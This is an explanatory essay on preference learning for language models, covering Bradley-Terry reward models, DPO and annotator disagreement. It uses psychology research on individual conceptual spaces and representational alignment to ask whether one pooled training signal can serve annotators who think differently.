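# Whether one preference-learning signal can serve annotators who think differently

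## How comparisons from many people become one training signal

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then ask people, called annotators, which of two or more answers they prefer, and adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version of this step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many annotators contribute, and they often disagree. The standard methods still compute a pooled signal, a single training target based on all their choices regardless of who made which. Whether such a signal can serve people who think differently depends on why they disagree and on what serving them means.

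Developers turned to comparisons because hand-written reward rules work badly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and an engineer writes the rule for assigning it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how a system exploits a rule that is slightly wrong, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid losing points. Nobody has a formula for a good letter of condolence or a good answer to a legal question. But people can usually say which of two answers is better, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this is often much easier than writing the ideal answer.

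### Collecting the comparisons

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which one the annotator preferred. Liu and his co-authors take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. They could have preferred it because it was more accurate, more cautious or fuller, but the comparison doesn't record the reason.

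Developers differ in how they gather these records. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave each annotator four to nine answers to the same prompt. The annotator scored each answer from 1 to 7, flagged problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and dropped the tied ones, so nine answers gave up to 36 pairs. Chalkidis found no mention of the scores or flags in the account of how OpenAI trained on the data.

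Anthropic's annotators chatted with a model instead. At each of the model's turns, they picked one of two replies to continue with and marked how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. For Llama 2, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons and used the strength of each preference, requiring a wider gap in reward where the annotator had reported a clearer difference. In all three cases, the next stage of training receives only a pair of answers, which one was preferred, and sometimes how strongly.

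### The Bradley-Terry model

The next stage turns winners into numbers. A reward model is a model trained on preference comparisons to give any output a score, and nearly everyone fits it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x) for the reward of output x, with the prompt held fixed. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that an annotator prefers x to y at

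P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward has meaning only relative to other rewards.

The developer fits the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, this means maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues work through the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text. Fitting is then a logistic regression on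 the feature differences between the two outputs. The regression yields one weight per feature, and the same weights apply to every annotator.

### Training on the reward

Once the rewards exist, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. Chasing the score alone goes wrong for the reason that hand-written rewards do, because the model drifts towards whatever flaws the reward model has. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

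expected reward − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. The proximal policy optimisation algorithm increases the objective in small steps. The exact solution can also be derived mathematically. The best model gives output x with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability for x multiplied by e^(r(x)/τ).

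Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, takes that solution and solves it for the reward. The reward r(x) equals τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of x, plus a constant that is the same for every output to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. The resulting loss contains the language model's own probabilities and no separate reward model, so the developer can train on the comparisons directly. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and Alibaba used it for Qwen2, according to Chalkidis. DPO saves a good deal of computing, but as Liu and colleagues note, it still assumes that one scale of reward lies behind everybody's choices. It therefore pools different people's preferences just as much as training a separate reward model does.

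### Two annotators against one

The loss is summed over comparisons without identifying which annotator made each one. Liu and colleagues point out that using this formula means assuming that all annotators share one mechanism of preference, and therefore that it doesn't matter which of them supplied a given label.

Suppose three annotators compare the same two outputs, and two prefer x while one prefers y. If d is the reward of x minus the reward of y, the log-likelihood of the three choices is 2 log σ(d) + log σ(−d). This is greatest when σ(d) = 2/3, so the fitted d is ln 2, or about 0.69. The fitted value is the same whether the third annotator clicked the wrong button or wants something different. It would also be the same if all three had the same preferences but wavered, each choosing x two times in three.

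Some teams settle disagreements between annotators before fitting. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language technology papers report their annotation, lists several methods, including majority vote, adjudication by an expert, a third annotator as tie-breaker, discussion until consensus, and "soft" labels that keep the split. A majority vote would record only that x won, whereas averaging lets the dissenting vote affect the result. With the majority label, the likelihood for that pair alone keeps rising as d grows, so only the rest of the data limits d.

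Preference datasets often don't show where annotators disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), who argue in *Position* for keeping annotators' disagreements in the data, observe that the major public datasets contain either one annotator's label per item or a single merged label. With one annotator's label per item, the three judgements in the example are attached to three similar prompts, and the reward model averages over them because it uses the same weights for all three.

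The later stage of training can widen the split. Suppose the starting model gives x and y equally often. With τ at 1, the exact solution makes x twice as likely as y, which happens to match the annotators' two-to-one vote. With τ at 0.1, the ratio rises to 2 to the tenth power, so the trained model gives x in 99.9 per cent of cases, even though no one decided that the third annotator was wrong.

Whether that is a loss depends on why she chose y. Suppose the prompt asks how much of a common painkiller is safe after drinking, x gives figures, and y gives none and sends the reader to a pharmacist. The annotators' instruction is to choose the less harmful answer. The dissent can then have three sources:

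- Noise. She was tired, or misread the question, and on another day would have chosen x.
- A different concept. She wants to avoid harm as much as the others do, but for her dosage figures belong with dangerous advice, and for them they belong with the leaflet in the packet. Her conceptual space, the arrangement in which similar things lie close together, differs from theirs.
- Different values. She agrees that the figures are leaflet material and still thinks a chatbot ought to be more careful than a leaflet.

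More labels fix the first, and a sharper definition in the instructions might fix the second, but neither helps with the third. Developers have not always tried to sharpen the definition. Anthropic's early team, in a passage that Chalkidis quotes, "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", hoping to get diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd.

Some evidence on how much of the disagreement is noise comes from feedback on language models. Xu and colleagues report that, in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, more than 30 per cent of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error. They acknowledge that error is hard to tell from genuine variation in practice, so the figure is approximate. They also put all other disagreement in one category, which leaves out the more interesting distinction between differences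 in concepts and differences in values.

The most common statistical fix deals only with noise. It gives each annotator a reliability β and sets the probability of preferring x to y at σ(β(r(x) − r(y))). This brings annotator identity back into the formula, but only as a measure of carefulness. As long as β is positive, all annotators rank the outputs in the same order and differ only in how consistently they follow it. The model can represent an annotator who consistently prefers the opposite only by giving her a β near zero, which treats her choices as nearly random.

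### Three meanings of "serve"

An annotator's gain from training is how much better a model does by that annotator's own judgements after training than before. If uᵢ is the model's score on some test by annotator i's judgements, the gain is uᵢ(after) − uᵢ(before). For a chatbot, the score might be the share of its answers that the annotator judges the better of two. For a reward model, it might be the share of the annotator's held-out comparisons that the model predicts correctly. Shares are easier to compare across annotators than reward units because they run from 0 to 1 for everyone. Reward units have no common scale, and comparing one person's units with another's is an old, unsolved problem.

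A pooled signal can serve its annotators in three senses: the average gain is positive, every annotator's gain is positive, or all the gains are equal. If every annotator gains, the average is positive, but the reverse does not hold. Gains can be equal even when everyone is worse off, as when three people each lose 0.10. Unequal gains can also be better for everyone than equal ones. For example, gains of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.03 leave all three annotators better off than equal gains of 0.02 would.

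In the painkiller example, the pooled signal can serve the annotators in one sense but not in another. Before training, x and y appear equally often, so every annotator gets the answer she prefers half the time. After training, the model almost always gives x. If the third annotator misclicked, all three gain 0.5, and the signal serves them in every sense. If she does prefer y, she loses 0.5 while the others gain 0.5 each, and the average gain is still positive at about 0.17. The comparisons, the fitted reward and the trained model are identical in the two cases. Whether one signal can serve annotators who think differently therefore depends on which sense is meant, and even when that is specified, the pooled data may not be enough to settle the question.

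The standard loss has no term for any person's gain, so nothing in it ensures that the second or third sense is met. Liu and colleagues treat choosing what to estimate as a step that comes before the statistics. The analyst must decide whether to estimate an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or an aggregate that is robust across them, and then ask whether sparse and conflicting comparisons can identify it.

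Xu and colleagues propose an alternative to gain called minority regret, which measures how much worse a minority group does than it would with the best model that could have been built for it. The two measures can support different conclusions. If an annotator's score rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but a model trained for her alone would have reached 0.80, her gain is 0.05 and her regret is 0.25. Someone content with the second sense of "serve" would accept that result.

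### Who the annotators are

All these quantities depend on who is in the annotator pool, and the pools behind the best-documented models were small and selected in particular ways. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to Chalkidis, just over half of them lived in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States; three quarters were under 35, and about 90 per cent had a degree. OpenAI also screened candidates partly on how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Anthropic recruited workers in the United States, at first from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and chose the most prolific without filtering for agreement. About 68 per cent were White and more than 70 per cent had a degree.

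Screening annotators for agreement makes them look more united than the public they represent, and training them has a similar effect. *PLLuM* (2025), the report on a family of Polish language models, is one of the few recent reports to describe how annotators were recruited. Candidates had to rate model answers from 1 to 5 for factual correctness, safety, fairness and language before they could join. Those accepted received individual reports and attended group debriefings, partly to align how they interpreted the guidelines, and the team credits this procedure with high agreement. The practice is sensible if disagreement comes from noise or confusion over concepts, but it also makes high agreement among trained annotators weak evidence that users would agree.

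Outsiders know much less about more recent commercial models. Chalkidis, whose audit extends to GPT-5 and Claude 4, found nothing further from OpenAI about its annotators after InstructGPT. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Alibaba's documents contain no information on hiring, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). Part of this silence may be innocent, since developers now rely heavily on comparisons and other data that models generate. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic documents in the audit do not make clear whether human comparisons are used in training at all.

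*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, twelve of them on how a company acquires its data. On average, the companies met 31 per cent of those twelve. IBM met all of them, Google a third, Anthropic a quarter, OpenAI one, and xAI none. These scores are only a rough guide to disclosure about annotation, because the twelve also cover web crawling, licensed text and synthetic data. Three concern data that people make for the developer, and cover where the data comes from, what instructions the workers get, and where the workers are and how they are paid and protected. A company could meet all three without revealing how often its annotators disagreed or how it handled their disagreements.

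This requires the individual labels. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets in which disagreement was so common, at first provided only the mean score from five annotators, but the separate annotations have since been released.

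## How people's conceptual spaces differ

An annotator who groups dosage figures with dangerous advice arranges the same answers differently from colleagues who group them with the information on a package leaflet. Psychologists have measured such arrangements for more than sixty years, mostly with pictures, faces and single words. Their results describe how people's arrangements can differ and how to detect the differences. But studies of how people arrange animals, faces and paintings cannot show how common each kind of difference is among people who judge chatbot answers.

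### Similarity as distance

A conceptual space gives each item a position on several dimensions, and the distance between two items represents how dissimilar they are. The best-known account is *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Every colour has a hue, a saturation and a brightness, and on his account the concept "red" is a region of that three-dimensional space. He proposed that natural concepts fill convex regions, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is too. Two people can disagree about a word because they draw the boundary of its region in different places, or because items that are close together in one person's space are farther apart in the other's.

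Nobody can observe the positions directly, but in 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed how to infer them from judgements of similarity. His procedure, a form of multidimensional scaling, moves points until the order of the distances between them matches the order of the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. He later argued that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, roughly as s = e^(−d).

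Many recent studies collect the judgements with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three items and picks the least similar. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, chose it for a study of faces partly because it spares people from naming any category. The third item also supplies a context. Someone who has to say whether two very different faces are alike may not know what to compare, and a third face makes some feature relevant. Picking k as the odd one out of i, j and k amounts to judging that i and j are the closest pair, and the usual model is

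P(k is the odd one) = e^(sim(i, j)) / (e^(sim(i, j)) + e^(sim(i, k)) + e^(sim(j, k))).

This extends the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model from two alternatives to three.

### Reweighting, reversal and one-off deviations

Suppose that people place animals on two dimensions, the first for being a bird and the second for living in water. A penguin is at (1, 1), a chicken at (1, 0) and a whale at (0, 1). In 1970 J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang of Bell Laboratories published a model called INDSCAL, in which everyone shares these positions and people differ only in how much each dimension counts. Person k's distance between items x and y is

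dₖ(x, y)² = wₖ₁(x₁ − y₁)² + wₖ₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …, with no weight below zero.

For a person with weights (0.8, 0.2), the penguin's squared distance is 0.2 from the chicken and 0.8 from the whale, so the whale is the odd one out. For a person with weights (0.2, 0.8), the distances are swapped and the chicken is the odd one out. Averaging the weights makes the penguin equally far from the chicken and the whale, which matches neither person's view.

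People who value the same qualities can prefer different answers because they weight those qualities differently, and averaging their weights can hide the disagreement. Suppose two annotators judge chatbot answers on detail (x₁) and caution (x₂), and annotator k gives each answer the score wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂. The first annotator gives the detailed answer (1, 0) a score of 0.8 and the cautious answer (0, 1) a score of 0.2, and the second annotator reverses these scores. The average weights give both answers 0.5, so a pooled signal would register a tie even though each annotator clearly prefers one answer.

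Reweighting can change which answer a person prefers only when the choice involves a trade-off. Everyone with positive weights prefers an answer at (1, 1), detailed and cautious, to one at (0, 1), which is equally cautious but less detailed. If annotators differ only in emphasis, a pooled signal can therefore still be right for all of them when one output is better on every dimension. This is no longer guaranteed under reversal, where a person values the opposite end of a dimension from most people. Someone who finds detail tiresome, with weights (−0.5, 0.5), gives the first answer 0 and the second 0.5.

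Carroll and Chang's more general model of 1972, IDIOSCAL, replaces the list of weights with a matrix Aₖ, a personal linear transform of the shared space:

dₖ(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ Aₖᵀ Aₖ (x − y).

The transform can stretch, flip, or mix dimensions. In an extreme case, a person's transform might keep only the first coordinate minus the second, which would put a penguin (1, 1) and a cow (0, 0) in the same place. No set of positive weights can do that. But a flip alone doesn't change any distances, because the formula squares the differences. Two people who value opposite ends of a dimension can therefore give identical similarity judgements, so a pure reversal shows up only in ratings or preferences.

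The last way people can differ is in their reactions to individual items. Person k's score for x becomes wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + … + eₖ(x), where eₖ(x) is her private reaction to x, such as a dislike of one painting that used to hang in her dentist's waiting room. Her other judgements don't help predict this reaction, so if most disagreement were of this kind, an annotator's past choices would not help predict her opinion of a new output.

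### How many versions of one concept

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the versions of an ordinary concept that people hold. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States online. Half judged ten animals, and half judged ten American politicians. Each participant had one of the ten as a target, such as a finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine, such as a whale and a penguin. Each pair appeared twice, and each time the participant chose which of the two was more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

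Each participant's first answers form a string of 36 binary choices. The researchers grouped the strings using the Chinese restaurant process, a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. It is named after an imagined restaurant where each new customer joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant. The constant in this study was 1, which gives the ninetieth customer a one in 90 chance of starting a new table, so the method favours few groups before any data are considered. The data favour more groups, because people in the same group are expected to give similar answers. Marti and colleagues set the expected similarity at 88 per cent, the rate at which participants repeated their own first answer when a pair came up again.

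With up to about 100 people per word, the researchers found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To account for groups that nobody in the sample belonged to, they used an estimator that ecologists use to count species. Its simple form adds about f₁²/(2f₂) groups to the number observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For ten observed groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimated total is about 14. A refined version gave up to 50 for some words, and the researchers conclude that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. They estimate that two people picked at random share a variant 14 to 70 per cent of the time for an animal, depending on which one, and 13 to 33 per cent of the time for a politician.

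The evidence that people hold more than one version of a concept is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of versions. As Marti and colleagues point out, 36 questions about ten items will miss many differences, so the count could be too low. It could also be too high, because participants saw each pair twice in one session and may have remembered their first answer. If they did, the 88 per cent figure understates the noise, and the method splits people who share a concept. A clustering method will also sort people into separate groups even if they vary smoothly.

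The researchers also report that agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across words, with no significant difference between animals and politicians. They take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. However, these figures cannot be plain shares of matching answers. If a fraction p of people choose the first of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, yet agreement on some words was as low as 33 per cent. The 50 per cent is therefore hard to compare with the 88 per cent, and the contrast between the two domains depends on the clustering.

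A second experiment supports the main finding with a different method. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features of two animals or two politicians, and the same clustering gave 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be more about the word "graceful" than about seals.

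Participants were poor judges of how common their own view was. They guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them whatever the true share, except that their guesses rose for the answers with the widest agreement. Most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody else had given their answer. The study did not test annotators of chatbot answers, but if they are similar, an annotator with an unusual reading of "harmful" will see no reason to mention it, or to ask what the word means when the guideline leaves it undefined.

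### What an annotator's identity adds

A count of variants does not let a developer predict what one annotator will choose next. Andrews and colleagues built a model that does, from 638,180 odd-one-out judgements of 4,921 face photographs. The 1,645 annotators were told to ignore pose, expression and lighting, and each judgement carries its annotator's identifier and self-reported age, nationality, ancestry and gender. A neural network gives each face a position on dimensions with no negative values, and each annotator a gets a mask, a list of numbers mₐ₁, mₐ₂, … between 0 and 1. The similarity of faces x and y for that annotator is

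simₐ(x, y) = (mₐ₁x₁)(mₐ₁y₁) + (mₐ₂x₂)(mₐ₂y₂) + ….

A mask value near zero means that the annotator disregards that dimension. When the researchers trained the network without masks, 22 dimensions remained in use, and other people labelled them with descriptions such as "elderly", "wide face" and "balding". One dimension was for smiling, so the annotators had not managed to ignore expression. The mask is squared, so no dimension can count negatively. The model reweights dimensions, and its success cannot show whether some annotators need anything more than reweighting.

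Andrews and colleagues had 22 to 25 people judge each of 1,000 new triplets to find the best accuracy a single shared answer could reach. The most popular answer received 65.5 per cent of the votes on average, compared with the 33 per cent that guessing would give. A model that gives everyone the same answer cannot beat 65.5 per cent on these votes. The models with masks matched or exceeded that figure because they could give different annotators different answers.

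The ceiling is slightly too high, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed the shared triplets without that vote. For faces, a model fitted to about 130 of an annotator's own judgements predicted their answers slightly better (64.2 per cent) than the majority of the other 23 or so people did (62.5 per cent).

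Andrews and colleagues also tested whether annotators are interchangeable. On 56 faces the network had never seen, the model with masks predicted 61.7 per cent of judgements. Accuracy fell to 52.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled the annotators' names, so that each judgement went with a random person's mask. The drop shows that the masks contain personal information, but it exaggerates what personal modelling adds to a pooled model, because a stranger's weights can be worse than average ones. In a different task, where people arranged faces on a screen by impression, Higashi found that the rank correlation with a person's arrangements was 0.35 using the person's own fitted model, 0.30 using the population average and 0.26 using another individual's model.

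### Emphasis or direction

Neither the clusters nor the masks can show whether a person weights a dimension differently from others or reverses it. Higashi compared four nested models of these possibilities on ten public datasets covering about 20,000 people. The first makes the same prediction for everyone. The second multiplies the shared weights by positive personal factors, as INDSCAL does. The third allows each person any linear transform, as IDIOSCAL does, and the fourth adds a personal offset for each item. Each item has eight coordinates and each person has four numbers. A network infers those four numbers from as few as 10 to 20 of the person's judgements. Higashi tested every model on people absent from its training data, using some of each person's judgements to infer the four numbers and the rest to check the predictions. If predictions stop improving at a given model, the flexibility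 added by later models is unnecessary for predicting these judgements.

The table shows how much personal positive weights improve on the shared model, and how much further improvement comes from allowing any linear transform. The measures differ between rows, so improvements can be compared fairly only within a row.

| What people judged | People | Measure | Added by reweighting | Added by a free transform |
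|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, arranged by impression | 1,682 | rank correlation | +0.039 | +0.002 |
| Faces, attractiveness | 2,501 | correlation | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| Faces, odd one out | 504 | accuracy | +0.061 | −0.009 |
| Jokes, funniness | 10,849 | correlation | +0.039 | +0.004 |
| Photographs, beauty | 175 | correlation | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| Artworks, beauty | 551 | correlation | +0.123 | +0.021 |
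| The same artworks, second sample | 129 | correlation | +0.028 | +0.007 |

Reweighting was enough for most of the face data. But in one experiment, where people arranged only White faces, positive weights added nothing and the free transform added 0.018. Those participants were less consistent, and simulations with equally inconsistent artificial participants did not show which kind of difference had produced the result. Item-specific offsets did not help with new faces in any dataset, and in the attractiveness data they cut the correlation on new faces from 0.44 to 0.20.

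Higashi identifies a weakness in the comparison of models. The reweighting model learns its own dimensions, so it can store one dimension twice with opposite signs, then give more weight to one copy for some people and to the other copy for the rest. It did this for the artworks, reversing the difference between abstract and figurative art for 16 per cent of raters even though every personal factor was positive. What counts as reweighting therefore depends partly on which dimensions the analyst starts from.

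Higashi therefore also fitted each rater's weights directly from their own ratings and compared the weights' overall direction with the population's. In the attractiveness data, 1.6 per cent of raters had weights that pointed the opposite way. In another set, where 60 people had each rated 5,500 faces, none did. Because ratings can reveal a flip, both sets are better evidence on direction than the arrangements and the odd-one-out judgements. But both cover only attractiveness, so they don't show whether people would reverse one another on other judgements, such as how trustworthy a face looks.

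For artworks, 9.6 per cent of raters had overall preferences that ran opposite to the population's. Raters varied most along one direction, from abstract to figurative, which accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in their weights. Most people favoured figurative works, but 28 per cent of raters fell on the abstract side. The scores had one peak, and the population's position was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, so a normal distribution centred there would put about 27 per cent of people on the abstract side. A developer who wanted to treat these raters as a distinct minority would find no gap in the scores separating them from the rest.

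In a second sample of 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, who judged 2,345 of the same works, only 3.1 per cent pointed the opposite way overall. The figure was 9.6 per cent in the first sample, which was mostly European and recruited from the general public. Cutting the first sample to 129 raters did not remove the difference. The samples also differed in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, so the cause is unknown, but the share of people who point the opposite way clearly doesn't depend on the paintings alone. Pointing the opposite way doesn't seem to be a personality trait either. The same 129 people also rated clothes and landscapes, and those who valued the opposite end of a shared direction in one domain were no more likely to do so in another. How closely a person followed the population did carry over weakly between domains, with correlations of 0.19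 to 0.29.

Higashi's study is a single-author reanalysis. Higashi did not preregister the hypotheses and formulated the four levels after analysing the first dataset. An AI coding agent wrote and ran the analysis code to Higashi's specifications. No dataset had the same participants rate both faces and art, so the contrast between the two also compares different people. The free transform gave almost no benefit on a second set of photographs (+0.003), unlike on the set in the table. Beauty ratings also record liking, and someone who prefers abstract paintings may agree with everybody else about which paintings are abstract, so the reversals found in art are not necessarily differences in concepts.

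A further difficulty is that a few shared dimensions may describe people's differences over faces much better than their differences over writing. The evidence comes from the jokes, which are the closest material to chatbot answers because they are text. After 50 jokes, Higashi's main model, which has eight dimensions, improved on the population average by 0.06. A simpler method, which uses no shared dimensions and predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar taste, improved on it by 0.10 after 50 jokes and 0.13 after 100.

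### Telling a stable difference from noise

In all of these models, careless answers could look like individual differences. Researchers guard against this by checking whether each person's judgements are consistent. A retest repeats a question, perhaps on another day. Split-half reliability randomly divides each person's judgements into two sets, derives the same quantity from each, and correlates the results across people. A difference between people that appears in only one half is noise. One that appears in both could still reflect a stable habit in using the rating scale, such as favouring the top, so many analyses first subtract each person's average.

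Single judgements often look very unreliable by this standard, even when the person making them is consistent. In the set of 5,500 faces, seven people rated everything twice. After Higashi removed each rater's average and each face's average, the retest correlation of what remained was 0.12. Yet when he pooled across thousands of faces, the pattern of which raters resembled which had a split-half reliability of 0.975. Pooling helps because, by the Spearman-Brown formula from test theory, the average of n comparable judgements has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one judgement. With r at 0.12, fifty judgements that bear on the same preference reach about 0.87. The preference for abstract over figurative art was steadier than that, correlating at 0.96 between two halves of the artworks.

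People can also disagree a lot without their differences being very stable or predictable. When 55 people rated the pleasantness of odours, personal and odour averages left 68 per cent of the variance unexplained. But on repeated odours, the unexplained parts of the ratings correlated at only 0.31, and no personal model predicted better than the average. The amount of disagreement in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much a personal model could learn from it.

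People who respond consistently within one session may respond less consistently days later. In the experiment where people arranged faces by impression, the four numbers describing each person agreed at 0.77 between two parts of one session (1 is perfect agreement), but at only 0.49 when the task was repeated on a later day. Marti and colleagues measured consistency only within a session, so some of their variants may be moods or passing interpretations.

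For language-model feedback, these checks require a record of who made each judgement and enough judgements from each person. A dataset that contains only labels merged across annotators can't be used for a retest or a split-half analysis. If an annotator contributes only five comparisons, each on an unrelated prompt, there is too little data to split usefully.

### Whether demographic labels predict the differences

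Andrews and colleagues found some support for recruiting annotators by age, sex and nationality instead of doing all this measurement. They took annotators with at least 200 judgements, kept the two largest groups for each attribute (Americans and Indians, for nationality), and trained simple classifiers to tell the groups apart from the masks alone. The classifiers predicted every attribute better than chance. Given one random annotator from each group, the nationality and ancestry classifiers could tell which was which 86 to 88 per cent of the time.

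Higashi used the same face judgements and could hardly recover people's region of ancestry, sex or age from each person's four numbers. Other datasets gave similar results. Among the art raters, the numbers accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance in preference for abstract works, 2 per cent in interest in art, and none in age. In the attractiveness data, people differed most in whether they favoured male or female faces, and the numbers predicted that preference well. But using the numbers to sort raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation gave an accuracy of only 0.33, where chance was 0.25.

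The two analyses of the face judgements could both be right. Four numbers fitted to predict judgements may discard small differences that a mask with many more entries retains, and two large groups are easier to separate than a full range of backgrounds. The masks may also reflect how carefully annotators worked, as well as what they emphasised. A mask near zero fits an annotator who answers at random, because it makes all three choices equally likely. If annotators in one country worked faster or less carefully, a classifier could identify them from the overall size of their masks. Andrews and colleagues removed overly fast and repetitive annotators, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

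An annotator's group may be predictable from their mask even when the group is a poor guide to the mask, because two groups can differ reliably on average while most of the variation lies within each of them. A developer who knows only an annotator's nationality needs to predict the mask. The choice of annotators can still matter a great deal, as the two samples of art raters show. A demographically balanced pool may therefore include conceptual differences that a narrow one lacks, but it does not identify which annotators hold them. In most of Higashi's datasets, ten to twenty judgements from each person were a better guide to those individual differences. Reward models with personal weights also start from a record of each person's judgements.

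## Measuring how far a model's representation is from a person's

In the simplest kind of reward model, the fitted weights can use only the distinctions that the network already draws between answers. If the network represents two answers as similar and an annotator sees them as very different, the mismatch exists before anyone fits a reward. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same items with the same similarity structure. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces attempts to measure it in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. A network may represent an item with thousands of numbers, none of which matches a dimension that a person uses. The usual measures therefore compare relations among items, which don't depend on how either system arranges its axes.

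### Correlating two dissimilarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis compares how a person and a network represent the same n items. The person judges how dissimilar each pair of items is. The network's distance for each pair is calculated from its activations, the numbers its units output for each item, and is commonly one minus the correlation between the two items' activations. Each set of distances forms a dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per item and zeros on the diagonal. The matrix is symmetric, so the researcher takes only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, lists them in the same order for the person and the network, and correlates the two lists.

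Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating the ranks of the distances, since there is seldom reason to expect a linear relation between two systems' distances. The choice of rank correlation can change which model scores best. In their simulation, Spearman's coefficient ranked two crude models, which mostly sorted items into categories, above the model that had generated the data. Kendall's τ_A ranked the generating model first. It counts the pairs of distances that the two lists put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite order.

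Rank correlation is unaffected by the overall scale of the distances or by any stretching that keeps their order. Like any measure based on distances, it also can't detect reversals, so a model could match a person's distance matrix perfectly without showing whether she likes or hates long answers.

Averaging people's matrices before the comparison can hide a great deal. Take four chatbot answers at the corners of a square: each is either brief or detailed, and either bold or cautious. Annotator A attends only to detail, annotator B attends only to caution, and a model gives both dimensions a weight of one half. The six pairs of answers have these distances:

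| Pairs of answers | A | B | Average of A and B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs that differ only in detail | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Two pairs that differ only in caution | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Two pairs that differ in both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model's distances correlate 1.0 with the average, but only 0.5 with either A's or B's. A's and B's distances correlate −0.5 with each other. A model can therefore match a group's average perfectly without closely matching anyone in the group.

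Real groups are usually less divided. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (2013), 118 of the 120 correlations between pairs of participants were significantly above zero. But one participant, who reported arranging the objects by shape instead of by category, fell outside the others' cluster, and that person's matrix was closer to simple models based on image features. An average over sixteen people barely reflects such a person's judgments.

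### Odd-one-out accuracy

A complete matrix requires many more judgements as the number of items grows. The 1,854 everyday objects in THINGS, a public collection of photographs, form 1.06 billion possible triplets. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.70 million odd-one-out judgements on triplets of these objects from 12,340 people for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. A network can be scored directly on such judgements.

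Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, calculate the similarity of images i and j from their activations xᵢ and xⱼ as

S(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. Within each triplet, the network's closest pair stays together and the third image is its odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which that image is also the person's choice. The measure ignores how clear each choice was. A cat, a dog and a candelabra make an easy triplet, a knife, a table and a candelabra an ambiguous one, and the two count equally.

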